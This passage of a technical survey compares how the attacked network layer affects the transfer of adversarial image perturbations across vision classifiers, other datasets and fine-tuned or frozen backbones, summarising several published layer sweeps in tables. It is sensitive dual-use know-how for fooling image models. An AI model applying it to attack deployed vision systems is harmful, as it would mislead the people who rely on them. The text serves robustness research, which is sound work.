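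Testing more images makes the scores for the chosen targets more precise, but it can't show how other targets would behave. Results can differ even between targets with the same classes. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, success began to fall at an earlier layer for models trained to resist adversarial images than for ordinary ones. A sweep should therefore report each target's success at every layer tested, with the spread across repeats, as well as any average. Naming only the best layer hides how much better it was than the others.

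### Separate images or a trained generator

When an attack optimises each image separately, adding a layer to the sweep means running the attack on the test set again. For 1,000 images and 100 steps per image, this takes 100,000 forward and backward passes. When a generator produces the perturbations, its training loss depends on the attacked layer, so each candidate layer needs its own training run.

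Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, estimate how much computing time a layer search takes for generators trained on photographs containing several objects. Searching M layers takes M × N GPU hours per surrogate, where N is the full training time for one layer and M is about five. Their own generator trained on one graphics card in about 1 hour on the Pascal VOC dataset and about 10 hours on the larger MS-COCO, so a sweep would take about 5 hours per surrogate on Pascal VOC and 50 on MS-COCO. They add that the best layer may change with the training data, so every combination of surrogate and dataset would need a new search. They also use the estimate to argue for skipping the search and picking a layer whose output matches the size of CLIP's.

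One training run per layer may not be enough. Aich and colleagues trained the same generator five times with different random seeds, using VGG19 as the surrogate. VGG19's score ranged from 4.84% to 5.18%, but the score of ResNet-152, which wasn't used in training, ranged from 45.52% to 50.88%. A five-point gap between two layers could therefore come from the seed alone. Testing on more images wouldn't remove this error, because the same trained generator perturbs all of them. Running five seeds for each of five layers in three surrogates would take 75 training runs, or 75 hours on Pascal VOC and 750 on MS-COCO.

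A sweep that optimises images separately takes less compute, but it is not a safe replacement for one that trains generators. The two kinds of attack can differ greatly in strength. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Li and colleagues found that their best generator left the targets with 52.91% accuracy on average, compared with 31.14% for a strong attack that optimised images separately. The second attack worked on the model's output, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of depth, but it is a reason not to assume that the best layer for one method is also the best for the other.

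### Choosing the layer on other targets

Even a carefully run sweep can mislead if the tester picks the best layer for a target and then reports the score on that same target. Suppose five layers are equally strong and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The layer with the highest score will look, on average, about 2.3 points stronger than it is. Repeating the runs reduces this error, but the chosen layer may also suit that target unusually well, and repeats don't correct for that.

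Testing the chosen layer on new images solves only part of the problem, because the choice may also be fitted to the target models. Li and colleagues chose layers using 500 images separate from their 5,000 test images, but their main results use the same target models for choosing and testing. They therefore added 15 models that had played no part in the choice. The strongest feature-level attack with the basic optimiser left the original models with an average accuracy of 72.65% and the new ones with 79.27%. Part of that difference isn't due to the choice of layer, since accuracy also rose from 91.58% to 93.36% under a basic attack that involves no such choice.

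With few targets, the tester can hold out each one in turn, choose the layer using the others, and test the attack at that layer on the held-out target. The selection loss is how much weaker this attack is than one at the best layer for the held-out target. The following invented numbers give the percentage of each target's clean score that remains after the attack, so lower means stronger. Dividing by the clean score puts accuracy and mAP on a common scale.

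| Target | Shallow | Middle | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other classifier, same classes | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Classifier for another dataset | 50 | 48 | 62 |
| Object detector | 30 | 18 | 27 |

The rule is to choose the layer with the lowest mean over the two remaining targets.

| Held-out target | Mean of the other two (shallow, middle, deep) | Chosen layer | Score there | Best in hindsight | Selection loss |
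|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other classifier | 40, 33, 44.5 | Middle | 45 | 40 (deep) | 5 points |
| Other dataset | 45, 31.5, 33.5 | Middle | 48 | 48 (middle) | 0 points |
| Detector | 55, 46.5, 51 | Middle | 18 | 18 (middle) | 0 points |

The middle layer is selected every time, and the mean score on the held-out targets is 37. Picking the best layer separately for each target would have given 35.3, but that requires seeing the targets' scores first.

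The choice of the middle layer is less secure than its three wins suggest, because it leads the deep layer by only 2 points when the other dataset is held out. A little noise could reverse that order, and the tester would then choose the deep layer, which does 14 points worse on the held-out classifier. Even without noise, the tester would choose the deep layer in this round under a rule that picks the layer with the lowest worst-case score on the remaining targets. The deep layer's worst score is 40, and the middle layer's is 45. The tester should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results.

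## Sweeps where the target is another classifier for the same classes

In published sweeps of cross-model transfer, the best layer to attack in DenseNet-121 ranges from about a third of the way through the network to the end. Much of that spread comes from different definitions of success.

### The Activation Attack sweep

*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Activation Attack, which makes an image's features resemble those of an image from another class. The attacker picks a wrong class, takes a reference image r from it, and solves

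minimise ‖f_L(x′) − f_L(r)‖ within the budget ε.

If this works, the perturbed photograph of a dog has roughly the features of a plane at layer L, and the surrogate labels it a plane. The target should also label it a plane if it has learned similar features. The attack takes ten steps and uses the same momentum as MI-FGSM. In the layer sweep, ε is 0.07 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 18 out of 255.

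Most of the sweep uses CIFAR-10, with DenseNet-121 and VGG19 each serving as the surrogate. Attacks built on one are tested on the other and on ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the only pair is DenseNet-121 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as target. The paper reports the success rate as an error rate, along with targeted success, the share of images that the target assigns to the intended class. Both are computed only on images that the surrogate and target both classified correctly before the attack.

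The table gives the results against ResNet-50, with the strongest baseline, a targeted version of MI-FGSM, for comparison. The last column comes from the paper's *Supplemental Material* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019).

| Surrogate and dataset | Attack | Error on ResNet-50 | Targeted success on ResNet-50 | Targeted success on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Layer 21 | 91.5% | 75.1% | 99.8% |
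| | Baseline | 84.1% | 42.5% | 99.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Layer 6 | 80.8% | 55.6% | 99.3% |
| | Baseline | 76.2% | 37.7% | 91.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Layer 7 | 80.6% | 2.6% | 20.1% |
| | Baseline | 47.8% | 2.3% | 100.0% |

DenseNet-121 has 58 dense layers in four blocks. In the paper's numbering, layer 7 is the end of the second block, after 18 of the 58 dense layers, and layer 21 is the end of the last block, just before the classifier. VGG19's layer 6 is the ninth of its 16 convolutions. On CIFAR-10, the attack from DenseNet-121 was therefore strongest near the output, as the simple trade-off predicts for a similar target, while the attack from VGG19 was strongest in the middle of the network. On ImageNet, the early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 transferred better than the late ones, and Inkawhich and colleagues call layer 7 only "arguably" the best.

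These are the best layers in hindsight, so their margins over the baseline slightly overstate the attack's strength. Sampling noise is small, since about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images give a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. A bigger complication is that the reference image changes with the layer. The attacker draws a class at random, then searches a small library (100 images per class for CIFAR-10, 20 for ImageNet) for the image whose features at layer L are furthest from those of the image under attack. Results for two layers can therefore differ because of the reference image as well as the depth.

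Inkawhich and colleagues also report that their conclusions about depth hold at all the budgets they tested, which go down to 0.01. If limited room to perturb the image were the main constraint, a larger budget should have moved the best layer towards the input, and they mention no such shift. But their sweep omits the earliest layers, where limited room should matter most. It starts at the fourth dense layer of DenseNet-121 and leaves out VGG19's first two convolutions, which had very little effect on classification when perturbed.

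### Fooling a model and steering it

On ImageNet, the attack at layer 7 makes ResNet-50 misclassify four out of five images, but it sends only about one in forty to the intended class. Hitting that class is harder than causing a misclassification, which can be into any of the 999 wrong classes.

The contrast with CIFAR-10 is partly due to the number of classes. If ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only 0.08% of images would land in the intended one by chance, so the attack's 2.6% is still about 30 times chance. On CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong classes, chance would give about 10%, and the attack's 75% is about seven times that. The attack does move some ImageNet images toward the intended class, but far too few for someone who needs a specific wrong answer.

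The low figure has two causes. First, the attack fools DenseNet-121 on 98.1% of images but produces the intended class on only 20.1%. The supplement suggests that with so many classes, ten steps don't bring the features close enough to those of a single reference image. Second, only 8.6% of the images that reach the intended class on DenseNet-121 also reach it on ResNet-50. These make up 1.7% of all images, so roughly a third of the images that reached the intended class on ResNet-50 had not reached it on DenseNet-121. The baseline's images almost always reach the intended class on DenseNet-121 but almost never on ResNet-50.

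The low targeted success on ImageNet was probably due mainly to the original attack making poor use of what the two networks had in common. Inkawhich and colleagues attributed it to dissimilar decision boundaries, noting that these models are less accurate than the CIFAR-10 ones. In their 2020 study of feature distributions, they again attacked ResNet-50 from DenseNet-121, with ten steps and a slightly smaller perturbation limit of 16/255. They attacked the end of the third block and replaced the single reference image with a small classifier trained to recognize the intended class from features at that layer. Targeted success rose to 30.9%, so the networks were evidently similar enough for targeted attacks to transfer.

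In the same study, an attack that causes more errors can be worse at producing the target class, even at a fixed layer. One version, which also reduces the features' resemblance to the image's original class, raised ResNet-50's error to 91.9%, with targeted success of 23.4%. Another version, which instead rewards any large change in the features, raised error to only 81.7% but had targeted success of 30.9%.

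Fooling a classifier and steering it toward a chosen class also depend differently on depth. The study's early-layer attacks caused many errors but rarely produced the intended class. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that imitating a layer's features can move an image into a class only if those features capture the concept of that class. This seems right, and it sets a minimum depth for steering but not for fooling.

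In untargeted attacks on VGG19 using DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 as surrogates, the layers that had been best for targeted attacks were again among the strongest. At the best layer, the strongest method caused 37% error with a budget of 4/255 and 79% with 8/255, which was 9 and 27 points more than the best baseline, respectively. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, pure feature disruption was the best method by a small margin.

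### DenseNet-121 favours deep layers in another sweep

*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacks on deeper layers transfer better on ImageNet when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate. This seems to contradict the 2019 result for the same network, dataset and ε of 0.07.

Their attack differs in how it compares features. Euclidean distance matches two feature maps position by position, so an image with a dog on the left counts as far from one with a dog on the right. Gao and colleagues compare the feature vectors as unordered sets. Write s₁, …, s_M for the vectors at the M positions of the perturbed image's feature map and t₁, …, t_M for those of the reference image. The attack minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

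(1/M²) · [ Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + Σ k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − 2 Σ k(sᵢ, tⱼ) ],

where each sum runs over all pairs i, j. Their best results use k(s, t) = (s·t)². Shuffling the positions leaves the value unchanged, so the attack spends none of its budget on moving the dog. A cheaper variant only matches the mean and variance of each channel.

Gao and colleagues used four surrogates, each against the other three networks, and 5,000 images that all four classify correctly. They ran 20 steps of size ε/20, so no pixel could move further in total than in the 2019 attack. They measured only targeted success and a related rate among images that steer the surrogate. For the main sweep, they also made steering easier by targeting the class with the second-highest confidence on the clean image.

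The choice of target class has a large effect. When attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, their best method reached 38.0% targeted success for the second-ranked class, 11.2% for the 100th and 1.7% for the 1,000th. Plain MI-FGSM did better for the second-ranked class, at 52.8%, but reached only 0.2% for the 1,000th. When the target class is close to the correct one, a targeted attack is not much harder than an untargeted one, and attacking features has no clear advantage. This qualifies the finding in Wang and colleagues' benchmark that targeted attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final outputs.

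The paper gives two lists of best layers. Translated into positions, they are as follows.

| Surrogate | Best layer with a random intended class | Best layer with the second-ranked class |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 23, the 56th of 58 dense layers | 22, the 54th |
| ResNet-50 | 11, the 12th of 16 blocks | 14, the 15th |
| VGG19 | 10, the 13th of 16 convolutions | 14, the last pooling layer |
| Inception-v3 | 8, the 6th of 11 inception modules | 11, the 9th |

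The appendix uses the random-class list for the second-ranked class as well, and the paper attributes the same 38.0% to layer 22 in one place and layer 23 in another. This hardly matters for DenseNet-121, where both layers are near the end of the last block, but it matters more for the other three networks. Gao and colleagues describe the best layers of these networks as middle ones, but the last pooling layer of VGG19 is not in the middle, however the layers are counted.

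With the numbering translated, the DenseNet-121 results line up like this.

| Sweep | Dataset | Score behind the choice | Paper's number | Share of dense layers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | Error and targeted success | 21 | 100% |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | Mainly error | 7 | 31% |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2020 | ImageNet | Targeted success | 7 | 72% |
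| Gao and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet | Targeted success | 22 or 23 | 93% or 97% |

"Layer 7" is the end of the second block in one paper and the end of the third in the other, so using the same number in both networks would mean attacking different places. The only early result on ImageNet is also the only one based on error. Gao and colleagues did not measure error, so we can't tell from their sweep whether early layers fool models less often. I would therefore not call the 2019 and 2021 findings a conflict.

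The choice of score doesn't fully explain why the best layers differ. The 2020 and 2021 sweeps both rank layers by targeted success on ImageNet, yet their best layers for DenseNet-121 are more than 20 percentage points of depth apart. The objectives, intended classes and number of steps all differ, and no experiment varies them one at a time. The objective may matter. Gao and colleagues also ran the original Activation Attack at layer 23 with random classes, and it made ResNet-50 predict the intended class on 1.8% of images, slightly less than the 2.6% that the 2019 paper reports from layer 7. The image sets differ, so this is weak evidence about which layer is better, but there is no sign that the original attack works better at deeper layers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, however, the 2020 study and the random-class list of Gao and colleagues agree on the same block, the 12th of 16.

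### Does the curve depend on the target?

In their 2019 paper, Inkawhich and colleagues plotted attack strength against depth and found that the shape of the curve changed with the surrogate but hardly at all with the target. If this held generally, an attacker could run the sweep against a second model of their own, pick the best layer, and use it on a target they had never queried.

The claim in that paper rests on four CIFAR-10 curves, from two surrogates with two targets each. The ImageNet experiment has only one target, so it can't test the claim. The 2020 study adds six ImageNet curves, from three surrogates with two targets each, and Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the best layer will be the same for any target architecture. Gao and colleagues add twelve more curves, from four surrogates with three targets each, and see the same pattern.

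The twenty-two curves cover only four target architectures: DenseNet-121, VGG19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. All four are convolutional networks with ordinary training, and within each experiment they learned from the same images. If they respond to similar features, their curves will look alike, and the experiments include no very different target that might show another pattern. The papers also compare the curves by eye, which does not tell a tester the selection loss. That loss can be almost zero when two curves with broad, flat tops peak at different layers, but large when a sharp peak shifts only slightly.

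The supplement to the 2019 paper tests more targets on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Inkawhich and colleagues chose one layer of DenseNet-121 using only information from the surrogate, including how well its features separate the classes, and used that layer to attack five other networks. Errors ranged from 88.0% to 92.2%, and the attack beat all the baselines on all five. The same was true for a layer of VGG19 and one of MobileNetV2. These results show that a good layer can stay good across five targets, which is most of what an attacker wants, but without a full sweep we can't tell whether it was the best layer for any of them.

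### The sweeps of 2025

*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* provides evidence that the target does matter. Its sweep uses Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The attack, SAFER, is untargeted and estimates how much each feature at the chosen layer matters for the correct class by averaging gradients over 30 altered copies of the image. The alterations replace some blocks of the image with blocks from other classes and mix its frequency spectrum with a rotated copy of itself. SAFER then perturbs the original image to disrupt the features with the largest weights. Because the gradients depend on the correct label, SAFER is not a pure feature disruption attack.

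Attack success at first rises with depth against both ordinary targets and adversarially trained ones, whose training included adversarial images. It starts to decline slightly against the adversarially trained targets after Conv4a, the last plain convolution before the inception modules, but does not decline against the ordinary ones until after Mixed6a, the fourth of the 11 modules. Beyond Mixed6a, it falls clearly against both. So the effect of depth does depend on the target when the targets differ in training and not just in architecture.

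The early decline is only marginal, and the paper chooses Mixed5b, the first inception module, as a compromise. The curves are probably flat enough there for one layer to work well against both groups. At that layer, SAFER fooled four ordinary convolutional networks on 78.2% to 87.2% of images, compared with 33.0% to 42.4% for MI-FGSM. Against the three adversarially trained networks, SAFER reached 31.5% to 51.2%, compared with 7.7% to 15.9% for MI-FGSM. Against five vision transformers, SAFER reached 43.8% to 59.5%. The type of target therefore affects the success rate far more than it affects which layer is best.

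Inception-v3 is a second case in which the best depth depends on the goal. Success at fooling drops after the fourth module, while Gao and colleagues found that steering worked best at the sixth or ninth. The comparison is loose because the two attacks have different objectives, but it is consistent with the DenseNet-121 results.

The peak comes much later when the surrogate is a transformer. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained generators to disturb two ViT-B/16 transformers that had learned from images without labels. DINO learns to give matching descriptions of different views of an image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. They swept layers 1 to 11 and tested against 12 ImageNet classifiers: six convolutional networks, five transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions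 nor attention. For both surrogates, average success tended to rise with depth and then dropped at layer 11, so they attacked layer 10.

These targets are the most varied in any of these sweeps, and the drop at the end fits the idea that final layers are specific to the model. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the final layer is tuned to its training task. It is less clear why success keeps rising until so late in the network. Mahaut and Baroni's finding that DINOv2, a successor of DINO, keeps simple visual content in its late layers would explain this, but testing that would take a layer sweep on a transformer trained with labels, which Wu and colleagues do not report. Each point on their curves also comes from a separately trained generator, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be due only to the random seed.

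The chosen layer worked better against some models than others. With DINO as the only surrogate, attacking layer 10 fooled EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, on 88.5% of images but the transformer MaxViT on only 21.3%. The other transformers were not easy targets even though DINO is also a transformer. An average over 12 models can hide much of this variation.

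## Sweeps where the target was trained on other data or fine-tuned

If late features are specific to the surrogate's dataset, the best layer to attack should be closer to the input when the target was trained on different classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an appendix by attacking the same surrogates at several depths and comparing the effect on three groups of targets.

### The Beyond ImageNet Attack layer study

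The surrogates were the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. For each attacked layer, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate generator on ImageNet images, using their cosine objective and a budget of 10 out of 255. The generators then perturbed images from the targets' datasets without further training.

The first group of targets was coarse-grained, sorting images into broad classes, with one classifier each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and SVHN (house numbers). The second group was fine-grained, with three classifiers of different architectures for each of three datasets, covering 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft variants. The third group classified ImageNet itself.

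For ResNet-152, the most effective layer differed from group to group. The last column gives its position among the network's 50 residual blocks.

| Targets | Most effective layer | Blocks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained, other data | Conv2_3 | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| Fine-grained, other data | Conv3_8 | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| ImageNet | Conv5_3 | 50 of 50 (100%) |

Zhang and colleagues call Conv3_8 a middle layer, but less than a quarter of the network comes before it. They report that, across the surrogates, attacks on shallow and middle layers generally transferred better to other datasets, while attacks on deep layers transferred better between ImageNet models.

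This is the most direct evidence for the trade-off between strength and reach. The surrogate, training images, loss and budget stay the same, and each generator is tested against all three groups. The ranking of the layers reverses when the targets change. Bad training, or a layer that leaves little room for change, can't easily explain this, because either should make a generator do poorly against every group.

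The cause of the reversal is less clear from this study. The ImageNet averages in the paper's main results include the surrogate, ResNet-152. If the layer study averages the same way, part of Conv5_3's advantage is success against the surrogate rather than transfer. The layer study plots one curve per group of targets, so it doesn't show whether the best layer is the same for birds as for aircraft. All the targets are classifiers, so the study provides no evidence about detectors or segmentation models.

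### What the coarse-grained average hides

The main results, which use Conv3_8 for ResNet-152, show how uneven the coarse-grained group is.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 65.5% | 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 33.5% | 40.8 |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 69.9% | 7.7 |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 89.5% | 6.6 |

The two CIFAR datasets account for 83% of the total drop. If the drops are similarly uneven at other layers, the layer described as best for coarse-grained targets is mostly the layer that works best on CIFAR.

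Image size may also favour a shallow layer. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, while the generators were trained on ImageNet images 224 pixels wide. By the standard calculation for ResNet-152, each value at Conv2_3 depends on a window 35 pixels wide, and at Conv3_8 the window is 155 pixels wide. A generator trained against Conv3_8 can therefore learn patterns much larger than a CIFAR image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low resolution widens the gap between ImageNet and the coarse-grained datasets, though they don't connect this to the choice of layer.

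They also point out that the coarse-grained classifiers rescale pixel values differently from the ImageNet and fine-grained ones. When they randomly varied this rescaling while training the generators, with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the average accuracy of coarse-grained targets under attack fell from 66.7% to 62.9%. The attacked layer was the same in both cases, so part of the difficulty of fooling these targets is unrelated to depth. A cleaner test would use the same image size and rescaling for all targets and vary only their classes.

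### Compared with attacking the output

Zhang and colleagues compare their attack on an internal layer with the Cross-Domain Attack (CDA), an earlier method that trains a generator on a loss at the surrogate's output. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.8% on clean images to 66.4%, while the internal-layer attack lowers it to 57.4%. Over five training runs with different random seeds, accuracy under the internal-layer attack averaged 57.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so chance in training doesn't explain the nine-point gap.

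The table gives average accuracy after each attack. Average clean accuracy is 85.4% for the coarse-grained group and 90.9% for the fine-grained one.

| Surrogate | Coarse, internal layer | Coarse, CDA | Fine, internal layer | Fine, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.9% | 66.0% | 51.1% | 69.9% |
| VGG-19 | 59.9% | 74.3% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 65.9% | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 66.7% | 65.1% | 29.2% | 61.9% |

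On average, the internal attack lowers accuracy by about 17 points more than CDA on fine-grained targets, but by only 5 points more on coarse-grained ones. With DenseNet-169, CDA is slightly stronger on the coarse-grained group. These results use one layer per surrogate for all targets. For ResNet-152 that layer is Conv3_8, which suits fine-grained targets better than coarse-grained ones, so a shallower layer would probably have widened the internal attack's small lead on coarse-grained targets.

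With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, CDA is stronger against DenseNet-169 itself, leaving 0.6% accuracy compared with 6.5% for the internal attack. Against six other ImageNet models, the two are nearly equal, at 14.4% and 13.0%. Against the fine-grained classifiers, the internal attack leaves almost 33 points less accuracy than CDA. These results roughly fit the trade-off, but the coarse-grained targets are an exception, and the two attacks use different losses as well as different depths. *NAT* reports similar figures for fine-grained targets, where the internal attack leaves 50.9% accuracy and CDA leaves 70.7%.

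### The training data also limit reach

Attacking an internal layer doesn't guarantee broad transfer if the surrogate was trained on a narrow dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on about 5,800 bird photographs against a bird classifier. Its perturbations left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 82.6%, only slightly lower than the 83.6% left by CDA trained on the same photographs. Its advantage was larger against aircraft classifiers, where accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 71.2% for CDA.

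Aich and colleagues found a similar loss of reach when they trained the same kind of generator on Pascal VOC's multi-object scenes, using a ResNet-152 trained on those scenes as the surrogate. The nine fine-grained classifiers averaged 73.5% accuracy against this generator, compared with 47.1% against Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet generator. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was only two to three points weaker than the ImageNet generator.

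Aich and colleagues suspect that the layer chosen by hand for ImageNet no longer suits the new data. This is plausible, but the number of training images and the surrogate's weights changed too. Testing this would require a layer sweep on Pascal VOC.

Work from 2025 shows that attacks on deep layers can also transfer to other datasets. For their attack on self-supervised transformers, Wu and colleagues used ImageNet targets to choose layer 10 of 12, then tested the attack on the same seven datasets. The version that combines two transformers, DINO and MAE, was the strongest attack overall. Disturbing the transformers' attention as well as their other features helped against fine-grained targets but not against coarse-grained ones, so the two groups differ in more than their best depth. The deep layer's reach would again make sense if these transformers keep simple visual content until late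 in the network. In that case, the trade-off depends more on what a layer encodes than on its position.

Cross-domain attacks can now push a target model toward a chosen class as well as cause it to misclassify images. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains a generator to make an image's features resemble those of a chosen example image. Because the generator uses an example instead of a class label, it can target classes that the surrogate was never trained on.

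### Targets that inherit the surrogate's weights

Many users download a pre-trained vision model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own images. An attacker can download the same model and use it as the surrogate. The target then has different classes from the surrogate, as in the Beyond ImageNet study, but here its training starts from the surrogate's weights.

This changes the case for shallow layers. Write the pre-trained model as g(h(x)), where h stands for the early layers and g for the rest, and the fine-tuned model as g′(h′(x)). If fine-tuning leaves the early layers unchanged, then h′ = h and

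h′(x′) − h′(x) = h(x′) − h(x).

The target has inherited the surrogate's early features, so the disturbance that the attacker measures there in the surrogate also appears unchanged in the target. The attack can carry over even if those features are peculiar to that network rather than general. A deep attack loses this advantage if fine-tuning rewrites the late layers.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, built an attack on this idea. It computes a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image, without any information about the downstream task. The pattern solves

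maximise the average of ‖f_L(x + δ)‖² over ImageNet images, with no pixel of δ larger than 0.05,

where pixels run from 0 to 1, so the budget is just under 13 out of 255. The attack raises the activations at layer L until they mask the useful features. By default, L is the first layer.

In their main experiments, Ban and Dong used two ResNets pre-trained with SimCLRv2, which learns to match altered views of the same image, and a vision transformer pre-trained with MAE. They fine-tuned each network on ten datasets, including ones of cars, pets, food and textures, then divided each network into five blocks and attacked each block in turn. On average over the ten datasets, attacks on shallower blocks were stronger, but on ImageNet the middle blocks were the most vulnerable. Both results come from the same universal attack, so the best depth moved towards the input when the target was a fine-tuned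 model.

The next table gives the share of images misclassified after the attack on the first layer and after a universal attack on the output. For the output attack, Ban and Dong added a linear classifier to the pre-trained features. Without any attack, the fine-tuned models misclassify 12% to 14% of images on average.

| Pre-trained model | First layer: ImageNet | First layer: fine-tuned | Output: ImageNet | Output: fine-tuned |
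|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 37.4% | 66.9% | 94.6% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.5% | 71.2% | 93.7% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer | 94.2% | 94.0% | 97.7% | 67.0% |

Against the ResNets, the first-layer attack is weak on ImageNet. After fine-tuning it is strong, while the output attack loses much of its effect. The first-layer attack's strength is surprising because the trade-off implied that shallow attacks would work on many targets but only weakly on each. Against the transformer, the shallow attack is strong both on ImageNet and after fine-tuning.

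The averages again combine very different results for individual datasets. The first-layer attack on ResNet-101 makes the STL-10 model misclassify 90.5% of images but the CIFAR-10 model only 12.7%, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. With ResNet-50, the order reverses, and the rates are 34.6% for STL-10 and 68.3% for CIFAR-10. Similarity between the datasets' classes is therefore a poor predictor of which fine-tuned models an attack will fool.

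### How much fine-tuning changes each layer

Ban and Dong support the argument from inherited weights by measuring how much each layer's weights changed during fine-tuning. They used the Frobenius norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The norm grew with depth in all three networks.

For the ResNets, this comparison exaggerates the effect of depth, because the norm also grows with the number of weights. A 3 × 3 convolution in the last group of ResNet-50 has 64 times as many weights as one in the first group, so if every weight changed by the same amount, the norm would be eight times larger there. The transformer's blocks all have the same shape, so its curve is better evidence. However, a small change in weights can alter features a great deal. A direct test would measure how much the attack's feature shift changes between the pre-trained and the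 fine-tuned model.

Inherited weights also can't be the whole explanation. The ImageNet test presumably added only a new linear classifier to the pre-trained features, so the target inherited every other layer unchanged. Yet the first-layer attack on the ResNets was much less effective there than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to make the upper layers more sensitive to disturbances from earlier layers.

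Another of Ban and Dong's experiments also suggests that drifting away from the pre-trained weights does not protect a model. After five epochs of fine-tuning on STL-10, a model reached 95.4% accuracy on clean images and 55.0% on perturbed ones. By epoch 19, its clean accuracy had risen by 1.6 points, but its accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 29.0%.

Ban and Dong offer a second explanation, based on images rather than weights. A universal perturbation accumulates gradients from many images, and they measured the cosine similarity between these gradients. On ResNet-101 the average was 0.61 for the first-layer attack and below 0.01 for the output attack. Since shallow-layer gradients point in similar directions across ImageNet images, they may also point in similar directions to those for unfamiliar images.

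The argument is plausible, but little data supports it. Ban and Dong report that, across eight attacks, better agreement goes with higher success after fine-tuning. The relationship disappears when the first-layer attack is excluded, and the most successful of the remaining seven attacks is the one with the lowest agreement. The objective also matters, since dispersion reduction, which flattens features instead of raising them, averaged only 42.6% on the models fine-tuned from ResNet-101.

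Attacking the first layer loses nearly all of its advantage over attacking the output when the user includes adversarial examples in fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned this way from ResNet-50 misclassified an average of 30.5% of images under the first-layer attack and 28.8% under the output attack, including images they would have misclassified without an attack.

### When the backbone stays frozen

If the user trains only a new output layer and leaves the backbone unchanged, all its layers carry over exactly, so the argument from inherited weights implies that shallow layers should lose their special advantage. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, using a small DINOv2 transformer and a classifier for Pascal VOC.

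Pulfer and colleagues perturbed each image separately to change the direction of its features at one of the 12 layers. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on clean images. When the attack used the features of the image patches, accuracy fell to 0.1% at the last layer, which the classifier reads. Results at earlier layers were less regular, with accuracy at 49.9% after an attack on layer 1, 18.7% for layer 3, 72.6% for layer 5 and 9.8% for layer 8. They don't explain why attacks on the middle layers were weak. This weakness doesn't fit the simple trade-off, under which attacks on a target this similar should get steadily stronger with depth.

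They also ran their last-layer attack on models fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. Some were fully fine-tuned, and others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. The table gives accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, after the attack. MSN is another self-supervised training method.

| Pre-training | Frozen backbone | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
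|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

A deep attack thus still works when the target keeps the original weights, but largely fails when fine-tuning changes all of them. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) suggests that each output of a fine-tuned model may be a weighted sum of the pre-trained model's outputs. If so, an attack on the pre-trained model's outputs should transfer to the fine-tuned model. Such a relationship is plausible when the backbone hardly changes, but much less so after full fine-tuning.

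The results of Pulfer and colleagues can't be compared directly with those of Ban and Dong. Pulfer and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 out of 255, about a fifth of the largest change that Ban and Dong allowed per pixel, and they fitted each perturbation to its image. With a larger perturbation budget, the last-layer attack might therefore do better against fully fine-tuned models. The first layer also isn't always the best choice after full fine-tuning. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the most vulnerable layers near the input for MAE, in the middle for DINO and near the output for a supervised transformer. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a sweep would have to attack frozen, LoRA-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of the same backbone with one method and one budget.

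## Sweeps where the target does another task

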